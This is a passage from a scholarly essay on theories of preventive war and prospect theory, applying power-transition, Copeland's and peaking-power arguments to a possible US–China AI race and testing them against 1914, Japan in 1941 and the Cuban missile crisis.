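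Levy's work on preventive war treats that fear as a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. In a 1990 article on the July crisis, he argued that German leaders preferred a local war in which Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia, ranked a continental war against Russia and France second, and wanted to avoid a world war that included Britain. On this reading, they backed Austria-Hungary hoping to avoid war with Russia, which was the likely result if the gamble failed. They were willing to risk that war because they expected to face it later on worse terms.

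A risk-neutral leader could have taken that gamble, so the July crisis doesn't show that Bethmann Hollweg liked risk. But Levy lists leaders' attitudes to risk among the factors that affect the preventive motive, and they could have mattered here, because two chancellors with the same fear of Russia might have disagreed about whether a diplomatic victory in the Balkans was worth the chance of British intervention.

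Lieber, in *The New History of World War I*, argues from newly available evidence that German leaders deliberately provoked the war in order to dominate the continent. He says they knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody, and that they neither lost control of events nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. If he is right, they accepted a far worse gamble than Levy's account implies, so they either put an enormous value on dominating Europe or were unusually willing to take risks. His account is also a counterexample to Kim and Morrow's inference that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. Lieber and Copeland both argue that Germany started the war on purpose, but a wish to dominate the continent fits Copeland's theory less well than a wish for security would.

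Jack Snyder, who has long explained the First World War more by insecurity than by ambition, answered Lieber in their exchange, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber 2008). In *Better Now Than Later*, Snyder (2014) raises a problem for any explanation of 1914 based on the balance of power. He asks why all the continental great powers thought 1914 a favourable moment for war. If Germany's chances were getting worse because Russia's were getting better, Russia should have wanted to wait.

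Jack Snyder argues that worries about allies and conditions at home shaped each power's calculations, according to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*. Germany, for example, could count on Austria-Hungary in a war over Serbia but perhaps not in a war over something else. According to an essay on the political-science site Good Authority, every continental power's military doctrine also called for beginning with an attack, in the mistaken belief that attacking was the best defence, and these plans encouraged the idea that a preventive war might offer a way out.

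According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review, the historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts the view that Germany fought a preventive war but finds that Russian and French leaders thought in similar ways. If so, preventive reasoning by Germany's leaders would not by itself make Germany mainly responsible for the war.

The evidence favours Copeland over Organski about what German leaders feared, but it gives less support to the idea that relative decline predicts which state will attack. If leaders in Paris and St Petersburg also thought they should fight now rather than later, historians could have found a fear of decline in whichever of these governments had started the war. The same worry applies to Copeland's longer list of declining powers that attacked.

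### Most declining powers retreat

Both theories work backwards from famous wars. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent instead started with cases of decline and examined what followed. They identified eighteen occasions since 1870 when a great power fell in the ranking of great powers by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. In at least eleven and perhaps as many as fifteen of these cases, the declining state retrenched, meaning that it cut its military spending, reduced its commitments or shifted burdens onto allies. Six of the fifteen later recovered their rank, while none of the states that did not retrench recovered theirs.

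Britain before 1914 is a good example because, in Organski's account, Germany was overtaking it. Britain allied with Japan, settled its colonial quarrels with France and Russia, and brought its ships home, but it did not attack Germany.

This count is evidence against the view that decline usually leads to war, but Copeland's claim is narrower. He expects war from a state that has a military lead and sees its decline as deep and unavoidable, and most of the eighteen states had no such lead. A state can also fall a place in the economic rankings without fearing for its survival. MacDonald and Parent have therefore shown that decline by itself is a weak predictor of war, but it is still unclear how often Copeland's more specific conditions lead to war.

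They have also shown that retrenchment can be an attractive option. A leader who thinks it offers a fair chance of recovery has a good alternative to war, which should appeal to a cautious leader. Copeland's declining state is desperate largely because its leaders think only war will help.

A dominant power may also notice its decline too late. In *Power transition in process*, Duan asks why dominant powers so often fail to stop a challenger's rise. One reason is that they struggle to tell which state will become the challenger, especially when a rising state accommodates them early on to avoid hostility. Another is their confidence in their own position. A careful rising state can thus follow Copeland's advice to wait, and the dominant power may miss its chance for a preventive war without realising it.

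In *Lost in transition*, Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino (2009) find little support for the main predictions of power-transition theory. They argue that Europe and the wider world have almost never had a hegemon able to run the system in its own interest for long, so there was rarely a dominant state of the kind Organski described to overtake. Transitions are very rare, and most have been peaceful. Different rates of economic growth seldom cause them. More often, a war does, by ruining one power and leaving another on top.

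That last claim is the most damaging, because if wars produce transitions, finding the two close together in time is no evidence that the transitions caused the wars. Lebow and Valentino also find that when rising and dominant powers fight, neither is mainly trying to defend or revise the international order, which contradicts the motive Organski attributed to the challenger.

If there have been only a handful of real transitions between leading powers, we can't be confident that they are either dangerous or safe. This problem applies to every theory discussed here.

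### Powers that have peaked

Michael Beckley borrows from both theories. He argues, with Hal Brands in *Danger Zone* (2022) and alone in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), that the dangerous state is one that rose quickly and then slowed down. Growth has given it ambitions, a strong army and rivals alarmed enough to resist it. When growth falters, its leaders face discontent at home and the prospect of losing their gains, and they tend to become more repressive and to expand abroad in search of markets and resources. One of his examples is the United States, which built up its navy, annexed Hawaii and took territory from Spain after the depression of the 1890s.

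Beckley thinks China is such a power, with a shrinking workforce, heavy debts, slower growth and hostile neighbours. He considers it dangerous because it may never overtake the United States, which is nearly the opposite of Organski's reason.

Beckley's critics dispute the facts about China. In *China Is Still Rising* (2024), the economist Nicholas Lardy argued that the pessimists had misread recent economic data. Evan Medeiros, a former White House adviser on Asia, argued in *The Delusion of Peak China* (2024) that China's leaders don't believe their country has peaked. Medeiros's objection matters more here, because a leader who expects growth to resume has no reason to hurry. If he is right, Beckley's theory could be correct and still be of little use for predicting what Beijing will do.

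The aggression that Beckley describes also differs from the major war that Organski and Copeland try to explain. American expansion in the 1890s was aggressive, but it did not lead to a war with another leading power. A slowing China might likewise put more pressure on its neighbours and still take great care to avoid fighting the United States.

Beckley's argument also raises the question of why a slowdown should make a leader bolder. One answer is that the leader expects the odds to get worse and acts before they do. In that case, Copeland's theory already covers the peaking power, and the earlier rise isn't part of the explanation. The other answer is that the leader has come to see continued growth as normal after years of fast growth, so slower growth feels like a loss and the leader is more willing to gamble to avoid it. On this account, two states with identical prospects could behave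 differently because one used to grow faster, which gave its leader a different reference point. Much of the evidence for Beckley's theory fits either answer.

### Who would attack over AI?

The predicted attacker in a US–China contest over AI changes with the role that we give each country.

| Situation | Power-transition theory | Dynamic differentials theory | Peaking-power theory |
|---|---|---|---|
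| China is about to overtake the United States in AI | China, if dissatisfied | the United States | no clear prediction |
| The United States leads in AI and is pulling away | nobody | China, if the world is bipolar | China, if its wider economy has also slowed |
| China has peaked economically but remains strong | nobody, unless China is near parity | China, if it expects deep military decline | China |
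| The United States is declining overall but leads in AI | China, if near parity and dissatisfied | the United States, if AI cannot reverse its decline | no clear prediction |

The first row depends on the large assumption that AI can shift overall power. Copeland divides power into three kinds, and a lead in AI is at first mostly the kind he calls potential power. It has to turn into economic output, weapons or better operations before it changes who would win a war. If China took that lead while the United States still had the stronger armed forces, the United States would be in roughly the position Copeland gives Germany in 1914, ahead militarily but behind in what would determine future military strength.

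In the second row, China lags behind the United States. Power-transition theory implies that war becomes less likely as the gap widens, because the two countries move further from parity. Copeland's theory is less reassuring if they are the only two great powers, since he thinks a declining state in a bipolar world can attack even from second place. If Russia, India or a more united Europe also counts as a great power, his theory requires the attacker to have a significant military lead, which a lagging China would not have. His prediction therefore depends on whether the world is bipolar or multipolar, and almost nothing about AI itself settles that question.

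Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, draw on Copeland to ask whether a state would start a preventive war over AI. They give several reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attacker might not be able to destroy a rival's AI programme, and it is hard to imagine either side fighting a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it otherwise expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI.

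Copeland's theory helps explain why visibility would matter so much. Before an intelligence explosion, a laggard can hope to catch up, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Its decline is then not clearly deep or inevitable. Proof that a rival's AI was improving itself could change both judgements within weeks. The danger of war might therefore stay low for years and then rise very fast, whereas the Russian power that worried Moltke grew slowly.

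The frontrunner can also make the laggard's decline look more certain. Copeland later extended his approach to trade and to American policy towards China, in work that Responsible Statecraft describes using his term "dynamic realism". On trade, he mainly argues that a state that depends on others for vital goods becomes dangerous when it expects to lose access to them. Advanced AI chips could be such a good. If China's leaders concluded that they could never buy or make enough of them, a policy meant to preserve the American lead would also give them more reason to act before that lead grew.

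The two governments may disagree about which of them is rising and which is declining. Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of AI's capabilities are often wrong, and they quote President Trump's insistence that the United States is leading China and will continue to do so. An American leader who believes that has no preventive motive, whatever the true state of the race. But each side might instead conclude that it was the one in decline, and then both would have reason to think, as several governments did in 1914, that it was better to fight now than later.

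The leader's temperament matters more in some cases than in others. A Chinese leader who expected to overtake the United States would have to be impatient or willing to gamble to attack first, because waiting would improve China's odds. An American leader who thought Chinese AI threatened American survival could order an attack without any taste for risk. A Chinese leader whose country had peaked might attack without facing a new threat, if slower growth felt enough like a loss.

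## Prospect theory and gambling to avoid a loss

The idea that a leader might gamble because slower growth feels like a loss comes from prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed it in *Prospect Theory* to describe how people actually choose between risky options, because choices in experiments departed from expected utility in regular ways. Its formulas are more complicated than the rule political scientists often reduce it to, which is that people play safe when they are winning and gamble when they are losing. The differences matter most when a gamble could end in nuclear war.

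### How the theory works

Expected utility concerns final outcomes, such as how much wealth or territory someone ends up with. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point. If two governments each hold half of a disputed region, the one that used to hold all of it will probably see its half as a loss, while the one that used to hold none will see a gain.

People also weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students how large a possible win they would need to accept an even chance of losing $100. The median answer was $202.

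The third idea is diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before. Losing a second $50 hurts less than losing the first, so losing $100 doesn't seem twice as bad as losing $50. This makes people willing to gamble on losses.

Tversky and Kahneman combine these ideas in a value function, v. With their median estimates, it is

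- v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x;
- v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

The exponent of 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity, and 2.25 is the measure of loss aversion.

The last part of the theory is probability weighting. People give unlikely outcomes too much weight and likely ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman replace the probability p with a decision weight

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ),

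where the median γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5 per cent chance of a loss then counts as about 11 per cent, a 50 per cent chance as 45 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance as 85 per cent.

The 1992 version also changed the weighting of gambles with several outcomes. If two losses are possible, the worse one gets the weight w(p) and the milder one gets the remaining weight. This fixed a problem with the 1979 theory, which could imply that people would choose an option plainly inferior to another.

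### Likely losses and unlikely catastrophes

Suppose someone with these median estimates faces an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. A sure loss of s is just as bad as the gamble when

2.25 × s^0.88 = 2.25 × 0.454 × 100^0.88,

which gives s ≈ 41. The average loss is 50, but this person will gamble rather than accept any sure loss above 41. The students' own choices were close to the formula, since their median answer for this gamble was 42.

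Now suppose the same person faces a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000. The average loss is again 50. The weight on the loss is 0.1114, so s = 1,000 × 0.1114^(1/0.88) ≈ 83. This time the person will accept a sure loss of up to 83 to avoid the gamble.

The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 is on both sides of the equation, so it cancels out. Loss aversion therefore does not explain why leaders gamble when every outcome is a loss, although people often attribute this to leaders hating to lose. In the first case, diminishing sensitivity and the low weight on a 50 per cent chance each account for about half of the effect. In the second, diminishing sensitivity still favours the gamble, but the extra weight on a small probability reverses the choice. With these estimates, a leader switches from caution to gambling when the chance of the loss reaches about one in four.

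For gains the pattern runs the other way, as the students' median valuations show.

| Chance | Winning $100 | Losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | worth $14, so they prefer the gamble to its average of $5 | as bad as losing $8, so they would pay extra to avoid it |
| 95 per cent | worth $78, so they prefer a sure $95 | as bad as losing $84, so they prefer the gamble to losing $95 |

Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed the full pattern. They also found almost no correlation between a student's caution about likely gains and their caution about unlikely losses, or between caution about unlikely gains and caution about likely losses. They concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion or risk seeking. If that holds for heads of government, calling one of them a risk-taker is not very informative unless we specify the kind of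 risk.

A laggard's leader might face both of the worked cases at once. Decline looks likely, which encourages gambling, but the gamble carries a small chance of nuclear war, which discourages it. In an earlier example, a declining state would attack as long as the chance of a nuclear exchange was below one in sixteen. If we replace the probabilities with decision weights and change nothing else, that threshold falls to about one in fifty.

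This is mildly reassuring, but prospect theory is weakest for very small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman limit their claim about small probabilities to outcomes that are "not extreme", and their formula fits well only for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. Below that range, they say, people may greatly overweight a probability or ignore it altogether. The theory therefore does not predict whether a leader who hears that an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a nuclear war will give that chance great weight or treat it as zero.

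### What the laggard's leader counts as a loss

The prediction also depends heavily on the reference point. If decline is worth 40, victory 100 and defeat 0, as before, a risk-neutral leader fights when the chance of victory is above 40 per cent. The next table shows how that threshold changes with the reference point for a leader with the 1992 median estimates.

| Reference point | Decline feels like | Victory feels like | Defeat feels like | Fights if the chance of victory is above |
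|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, because the leader has already come to terms with decline | no change | a gain of 60 | a loss of 40 | 69 per cent |
| 50, parity with the rival | a loss of 10 | a gain of 50 | a loss of 50 | 53 per cent |
| 60, today's position | a loss of 20 | a gain of 40 | a loss of 60 | 43 per cent |
| 100, expected primacy | a loss of 60 | no change | a loss of 100 | 24 per cent |

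If the chance of victory is 35 per cent, only the leader who expected primacy goes to war. All four leaders face the same facts, and decline is a loss in three of the four rows.

The row for today's position is surprising because this leader sees decline as a loss and yet is slightly more cautious than a risk-neutral leader. Defeat would be a bigger loss, and losses count more than twice as much as gains, including the gain from a victory that brought more than the leader feels entitled to. Loss aversion stops affecting the choice only when the gamble can at best restore the reference point. Leaders are therefore most likely to gamble desperately when they think they are owed everything they might win.

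Tversky and Kahneman think people usually take their current position as their reference point, but Levy, in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, notes that expectations, aspirations and comparisons with others can replace it. He also reports that people adjust to gains almost at once but are slow to adjust to losses. A laggard that used to lead would therefore keep measuring itself against its old position, which makes it more dangerous than one that has always been behind.

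China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. If its leaders treat that goal as an expectation, they belong in the bottom row of the table. But governments set goals they don't expect to meet, so the announcement is weak evidence of their reference point. A Chinese leader who privately compares the country with where it stood in 2000 could see second place as a large gain.

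### How scholars have applied it to leaders

Levy derives several hypotheses about states from prospect theory. Leaders will take more risks to keep what they have than to get more. After a setback, they will try to recover what they lost even when the expected value doesn't justify the risk. They will also find it easier to deter a rival from making a gain than from recovering a loss.

Two of these tendencies make a bad combination. If one state seizes an advantage and quickly comes to regard it as its own, while the other still regards it as stolen, both believe they are defending themselves against a loss. (A frontrunner that sees its lead as its own property might not be as cautious as the simple rule about gains implies.)

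In *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998), Rose McDermott uses prospect theory to explain American decisions, including President Carter's attempt in April 1980 to free the hostages in Tehran by force. Diplomacy had stalled and Carter was losing support at home. He approved a complicated raid that failed, and eight American servicemen died. McDermott argues that Carter took the risk because he was already in a position of loss and the raid offered a chance to recover everything. A defender of expected utility could answer that Carter thought the raid had decent odds and that waiting longer would achieve nothing.

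Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks* (2004) is about great powers that intervene in regions of little direct importance to their security. He argues that leaders who expect to lose power or prestige choose risky interventions and then persist with them when they go badly. Japan's move toward war in 1940 and 1941 is one of his main cases.

### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, and Britain and the Netherlands followed. Japan had bought most of its oil from the United States, and its navy could not operate for much more than two years on its stored oil.

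Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval general staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without a dangerous operation but might survive with it. Tojo Hideki, who became prime minister in October 1941, warned that Japan would become a third-class nation within a few years if it did not act. In December, Japan attacked the United States, whose economy was several times larger than its own.

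This looks like the first worked case. Japan's leaders thought a severe loss was nearly certain if they waited, and they chose a gamble that might avoid it.

But a risk-neutral leader could also have preferred war to waiting. Suppose waiting was worth 10 to Japan, because it would run out of oil while the American navy grew. If victory was worth 100 and defeat 0, a war with a 25 per cent chance of victory was worth 25, so the choice can be explained without any special psychology. Copeland's account of declining powers could also explain it, as could his later argument about states that expect to lose access to vital goods. Japanese leaders also hoped that Germany would win in Europe and that the Americans would settle for a negotiated peace, which raised their estimate of the odds.

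It is harder to explain why Japan's leaders preferred war to a deal. The American terms, which Secretary of State Cordell Hull set out in late November, included withdrawal from China and Indochina. If withdrawal was worth 40, a risk-neutral leader would have withdrawn, because the expected value of war was only 25. A leader whose reference point was the whole empire would have fought, because the bottom row of the table shows that such a leader needs only a 24 per cent chance of victory, and the chance was 25 per cent.

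The Japanese army's refusal to withdraw from China provides some good evidence for prospect theory. Japan had held none of central China five years earlier, so withdrawal would have returned it to something like its old position. Yet Tojo, as army minister, argued in October that withdrawing would throw away the results of the war, and his refusal brought down the government of Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro. This fits Levy's hypotheses, since the army had quickly adjusted to its conquests and the lives it had already lost made it less willing to give them up.

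But Tojo also argued that withdrawal would endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. This is an ordinary calculation about the future, and the commitment problem strengthens it, since the United States could have asked for more once Japan had given up its position in China. If that danger reduced the value of withdrawal from 40 to 20, the risk-neutral leader would have fought too. Prospect theory offers a plausible explanation of why withdrawal was so hard to accept, but the case does not rule out the simpler explanation that Japan's leaders thought withdrawal would leave them weak and exposed.

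### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet Union, which was well behind the United States in long-range nuclear missiles, made the first move. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach American cities. He also wanted to protect Cuba's government from an American invasion. If Khrushchev's reference point was parity with the United States, or a safe communist Cuba, he was already facing a loss and gambled to avoid it.

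A risk-neutral leader might have done the same. The missiles would have brought a large improvement with few drawbacks if they had become operational before the Americans found them, and Khrushchev planned to announce them only then. Debs and Monteiro describe this temptation. Khrushchev misjudged the chance of discovery, but that doesn't show that he was risk-seeking.

President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba on 16 October. His advisers discussed accepting them, blockading the island, bombing the missile sites and invading. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the missiles made little difference to the nuclear balance. But Kennedy had publicly warned in September that he would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba, and on the first day of the crisis he remarked that he should have said the United States didn't care. He seems to have understood that his warning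 had helped make accepting the missiles a loss.

Kennedy chose the blockade, which was riskier than accepting the missiles but less risky than an air strike. Prospect theory does not necessarily predict this choice. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose accepting the missiles would have meant a loss of 30, while a blockade had a 90 per cent chance of a loss of 5 and a 10 per cent chance of leading to a war with a loss of 200. The blockade's expected loss is 24.5, so expected utility theory predicts that a risk-neutral president imposes it. Prospect theory, with the 1992 median estimates, predicts that a president accepts the missiles, because he gives extra weight to the small chance of war and so finds the blockade as bad as a sure loss of about 33.

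Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. At one in three, the blockade's average loss rises to 70, and the prospect-theory president treats it as a sure loss of 66. Either kind of president would then choose the blockade only if acceptance meant a very large loss, and their cut-offs are too close together for us to tell the two kinds apart from the historical record.

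The blockade also had an advantage that neither calculation includes. Kennedy could impose it, watch how Khrushchev reacted and still bomb the sites a few days later, whereas he could not take back an air strike. A leader could value this flexibility whatever his attitude to risk.

Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October, less than a week after Kennedy announced the blockade, which fits poorly with Levy's claim that it is harder to make a state undo something than to deter it from acting. The counterexample is imperfect, because Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey, which Khrushchev could count as gains. Expected utility again offers a simpler account, in which Khrushchev took a tolerable offer because he faced much stronger American forces around Cuba and a growing danger of war.

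### Reference points chosen after the fact

In both crises, scholars can describe the leaders who gambled as facing losses. But this doesn't explain why they gambled if scholars would have found a loss for any leader who did. Levy accepts that prospect theory lacks a theory of framing, which would explain how people come to see a choice in terms of gains or losses. Tversky and Kahneman say much the same about their own work.

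The objection is serious because the theory's predictions depend heavily on the reference point. In the laggard example, moving it from 40 to 100 cuts the necessary chance of victory from 69 to 24 per cent. An analyst who can choose the reference point after the decision has been made can therefore explain almost any decision.

One reply is to establish the reference point from evidence that predates the decision and does not depend on it. A historian might look at what a leader described as normal or rightful in earlier speeches and private papers, write down the theory's prediction, and only then look at what the leader did. Kennedy's September warning passes this test because he gave it before he knew about the missiles. Tojo's October argument is less useful because he was already arguing for a decision.

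Levy's point is that people adjust quickly to gains and slowly to losses. This implies that a leader who has just won something will defend it as if he had always had it, and that one who has just lost something will try to get it back. An analyst who claims that a leader happily accepted a recent defeat therefore has to explain why that leader didn't follow the usual pattern.

These replies make the theory testable in a careful study of a past decision. They help less with forecasts, because nobody outside a government can be sure whether its leaders judge gains and losses in AI against their current position, their rival's, or the one they once hoped for. Leaders may also change the comparison during a crisis.

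The same problem makes it hard to distinguish prospect theory from expected utility. Levy points out that if people always used the status quo as their reference point, an ordinary utility function with a kink and a bend at that point would produce both loss aversion and gambling to avoid losses. The theories clearly differ only when describing the same choice differently changes the decision. For example, doctors and patients are more likely to choose a treatment when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. Historians can almost never observe one leader facing the same crisis under two descriptions.

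### Groups and rivals

Prospect theory describes one person making one choice, but governments decide in groups. Levy considers the lack of any theory of collective decisions a major gap.

How much this matters depends on who has to agree to war. Suppose three members of a war cabinet have reference points of 50, 60 and 100 on the laggard's scale, and the chance of victory is 35 per cent. Only the third wants to fight, so a majority vote rejects war, but if the third member rules alone, the country goes to war. If the chance of victory rises to 45 per cent, the second member also wants to fight, and the majority votes for war.

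A group can also come to share one reference point, and it will then behave much like an individual. National plans, speeches and years of official propaganda could all have this effect. In Japan the army could block any settlement it considered a loss, so its reference point mattered more than the group's average. Applying the theory to a group therefore requires some knowledge of how the government works as well as of its leader's psychology.

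Levy's second complaint is that prospect theory does not address how states respond to each other. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* fills part of this gap by putting Tversky and Kahneman's value function into Fearon's model of bargaining and comparing four types of reference point.

A simple calculation shows why the type matters. Suppose two states with an even chance of victory are dividing a stake of 100, and war would destroy a tenth of it. If both leaders were risk-neutral, each would value war at 45, so an even split would suit both. If both leaders' preferences match the 1992 median estimates and each believes he is entitled to 50, each values war at only about 37, which leaves even more room for a deal. But if each believes the whole stake is rightfully his, each values war at about 52, and no split satisfies both because the two values add up to more than 100.

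The leaders in this example fail to agree because their expectations are incompatible, even though neither is misinformed and the balance of power is not shifting. Powell's coin toss would still be better for both than war, if each could trust the other to accept a loss. An AI race in which two governments each expect primacy would involve both incompatible expectations and the commitment problem.

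### From money to war

Most of the evidence for prospect theory comes from people choosing between sums of money in laboratories. Economists have long suspected that the odd choices the theory describes would disappear if the stakes were real and the subjects had practice.

The basic findings are fairly secure. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Pooled across countries, 16 of the 17 questions gave the same result as the original, as did 12 of the 13 comparisons that Kahneman and Tversky had used to build their theory. Within individual countries, 81 per cent of the effects replicated, and 77 per cent were smaller than in 1979.

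The pattern is real and widespread, though weaker than the original study suggested. The replication didn't test the 1992 estimates, which varied a good deal between the students who supplied them. The thresholds in the laggard table show which way reference points push a leader, but a figure like 43 per cent is not a measurement of any head of government.

Larger stakes do not seem to remove the effects. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. The students still valued a 5 per cent chance of a prize at about three times its expected value, but they showed little of the usual caution about likely gains. The experiment therefore supports the extra weight on small probabilities. Because the students could only win money, it did not directly test gambling to avoid a loss, which is the part of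 the theory that matters most for a laggard. Experiments on politicians use more relevant subjects, but they can't reproduce decisions in which a country is at stake.

Levy concludes that the experiments are sound enough and that the main difficulty is applying their results to foreign policy. He also warns that the usual willingness to gamble to avoid a loss may not hold when the possible loss is catastrophic. A person who would risk losing $100 to avoid a certain loss of $50 might not risk losing a capital city to avoid a smaller loss.

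Some evidence comes from officials conducting foreign policy rather than from students. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examines 100 trade disputes that the United States started under Section 301, a law that lets it retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. Consistent with loss aversion, American officials were more resolute when trying to prevent a loss than when seeking a new gain. But holding firm in a trade dispute is different from accepting a gamble with a worse average result, and the United States stood to lose, at most, some trade.

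## How individual leaders differ and how their attitudes to risk are measured

Two presidents who both want to avoid a loss may still differ greatly in how much danger they will accept to avoid it. Measuring that difference requires dealing with O'Neill's objection that an attitude to risk depends on a scale of outcomes, which rarely exists for war and peace. Even where several good scales exist, the same person can count as cautious on one and risk-seeking on another.

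O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years and whose utility for an annual interest rate i is i^1.5. Suppose an investment has an even chance of paying 6 or 14 per cent a year. The investor prefers it to a sure 10 per cent, the average of the two rates, and so looks risk-acceptant. But compound interest turns those rates into $17,908 and $37,072, which average $27,490, and the investor would rather have $27,490 for certain than take the gamble. Measured in money, the same person making the same choice is risk-averse. The gamble is worth about $26,900 to this investor, which is more than a steady 10 per cent would produce ($25,937) but less than the average payout. (O'Neill implies that the label always flips. With his formula it does so only at rates above about 6 per cent.)

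A lead in AI raises the same difficulty. One analyst might measure the lead in months and another in the extra economic output it brings. If output compounds, the same leader could appear risk-seeking when the lead is measured in months but risk-averse when it is measured in output.

O'Neill's method of comparing leaders, described earlier, avoids this problem. He also revives a little-used test that needs no scale. Suppose a president wants to keep the peace and to keep the lead in AI. The first policy has an even chance of achieving both goals or neither, while the second is certain to achieve exactly one, with an even chance of each. Both policies give each goal a 50 per cent chance, so it doesn't matter which goal the president cares about more. A president who prefers the first policy is risk-acceptant, and one who prefers the second is risk-averse. The test is sound, but leaders seldom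 face a choice between two such policies.

### Inferring risk from alliances and biographies

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita made two early attempts to measure attitudes to risk, and O'Neill criticises both. In his original theory of war, Bueno de Mesquita placed defeat, peace and victory at equal distances on a line. If a leader scores them 0, 60 and 100, peace is above the halfway score of 50, so the leader counts as risk-averse. But the equal spacing is arbitrary. If we split defeat into severe, ordinary and narrow defeat and space the five outcomes equally, with severe defeat at 0, peace is three-quarters of the way to victory and a risk-neutral leader would score it 75. The leader who scores it 60 now counts as risk-acceptant, even though the leader's preferences have not changed.

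Bueno de Mesquita's revised theory, published in 1985, infers a state's attitude to risk from its foreign-policy position, which in practice meant its alliances. For each set of alliances that a state could have, he added up what other states would expect to gain by attacking it. The lowest total marks the safest set and the highest marks the most dangerous. If those totals are 20 and 100 and the state's actual alliances give 40, the state is a quarter of the way from the safest set to the most dangerous and counts as fairly cautious. O'Neill replies that a state's alliances may be safe by luck, because it wanted them for other reasons.

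The measure also describes a state rather than a leader. Alliances often outlast the people who sign them, so the score may not change when a reckless leader replaces a careful one. It would be especially uninformative about China, whose only formal defence treaty, with North Korea, dates from 1961.

*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, compares the backgrounds of more than 2,000 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004 with the conflicts they went on to start. The backgrounds include military service, education, family and earlier careers. A related 2014 article by Horowitz and Stam found that the leaders most likely to start military disputes and wars were former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Perhaps military service makes force seem a normal tool of policy, while people who see combat also learn how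 much harm it does.

This approach can detect differences between leaders of the same country, which Bueno de Mesquita's cannot. But it measures how often people with similar backgrounds fought, which can depend on the odds, the stakes or an enemy's behaviour as well as on a leader's attitude to risk. Countries that expect trouble may also choose soldiers and rebels to lead them, so the link between background and war may partly reflect danger that already existed. The categories are also crude. Xi Jinping falls into one of the more warlike groups because he spent about three years in uniform as a secretary to a senior defence official, but a desk job without combat is probably weak evidence for a forecast.

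### What sitting politicians do in experiments

Experiments fit the definition of risk acceptance more closely because the researcher sets the odds and the outcomes. Most studies of politicians use a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which an outbreak threatens to kill 600 people. Some participants choose between a programme that saves 200 people for certain and one that has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Others read the same choice as 400 certain deaths against a one-in-three chance of no deaths. The expected number of deaths is 400 for every option, so only the wording can explain a difference between the groups.

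Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave this problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. Among the politicians, 41 per cent chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 80 per cent did when they read about deaths (*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*). The citizens' figures were 36 and 71 per cent. The wording therefore affected politicians' choices at least as much as citizens'. The pattern was clear in Belgium and Canada but not in Israel, where only 29 politicians took part.

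Studies in other countries have found similar results. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that the wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States. Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested 46 Dutch members of parliament, partly with gambles for real rewards. The politicians departed from expected utility in the direction that prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people did. Enrique Fatas and colleagues had found much the same among 32 Spanish politicians in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, where the politicians were less cautious about gains than students were and less willing to gamble when facing losses.

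Prospect theory's account of Japan in 1941 or of a laggard in AI, however, depends on circumstances that have become worse than the leader expected, not on how the same facts are described. Weinberg (2022), in *Feelings of Trust, Distrust and Risky Decision-Making in Political Office*, tested the effects of both on 128 members of parliament in Britain, Canada and South Africa. One question was a version of the disease problem. The other two kept the wording of the outcomes fixed and changed whether things were going better or worse than expected, first for the politician's party in the polls and then for the economy. In the economic question, the politician also had to defy party instructions to gamble.

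| Who answered, and what about | Chose the riskier option when gaining | Chose it when losing |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, disease (Sheffer and colleagues) | 36 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Politicians, disease (Sheffer and colleagues) | 41 per cent | 80 per cent |
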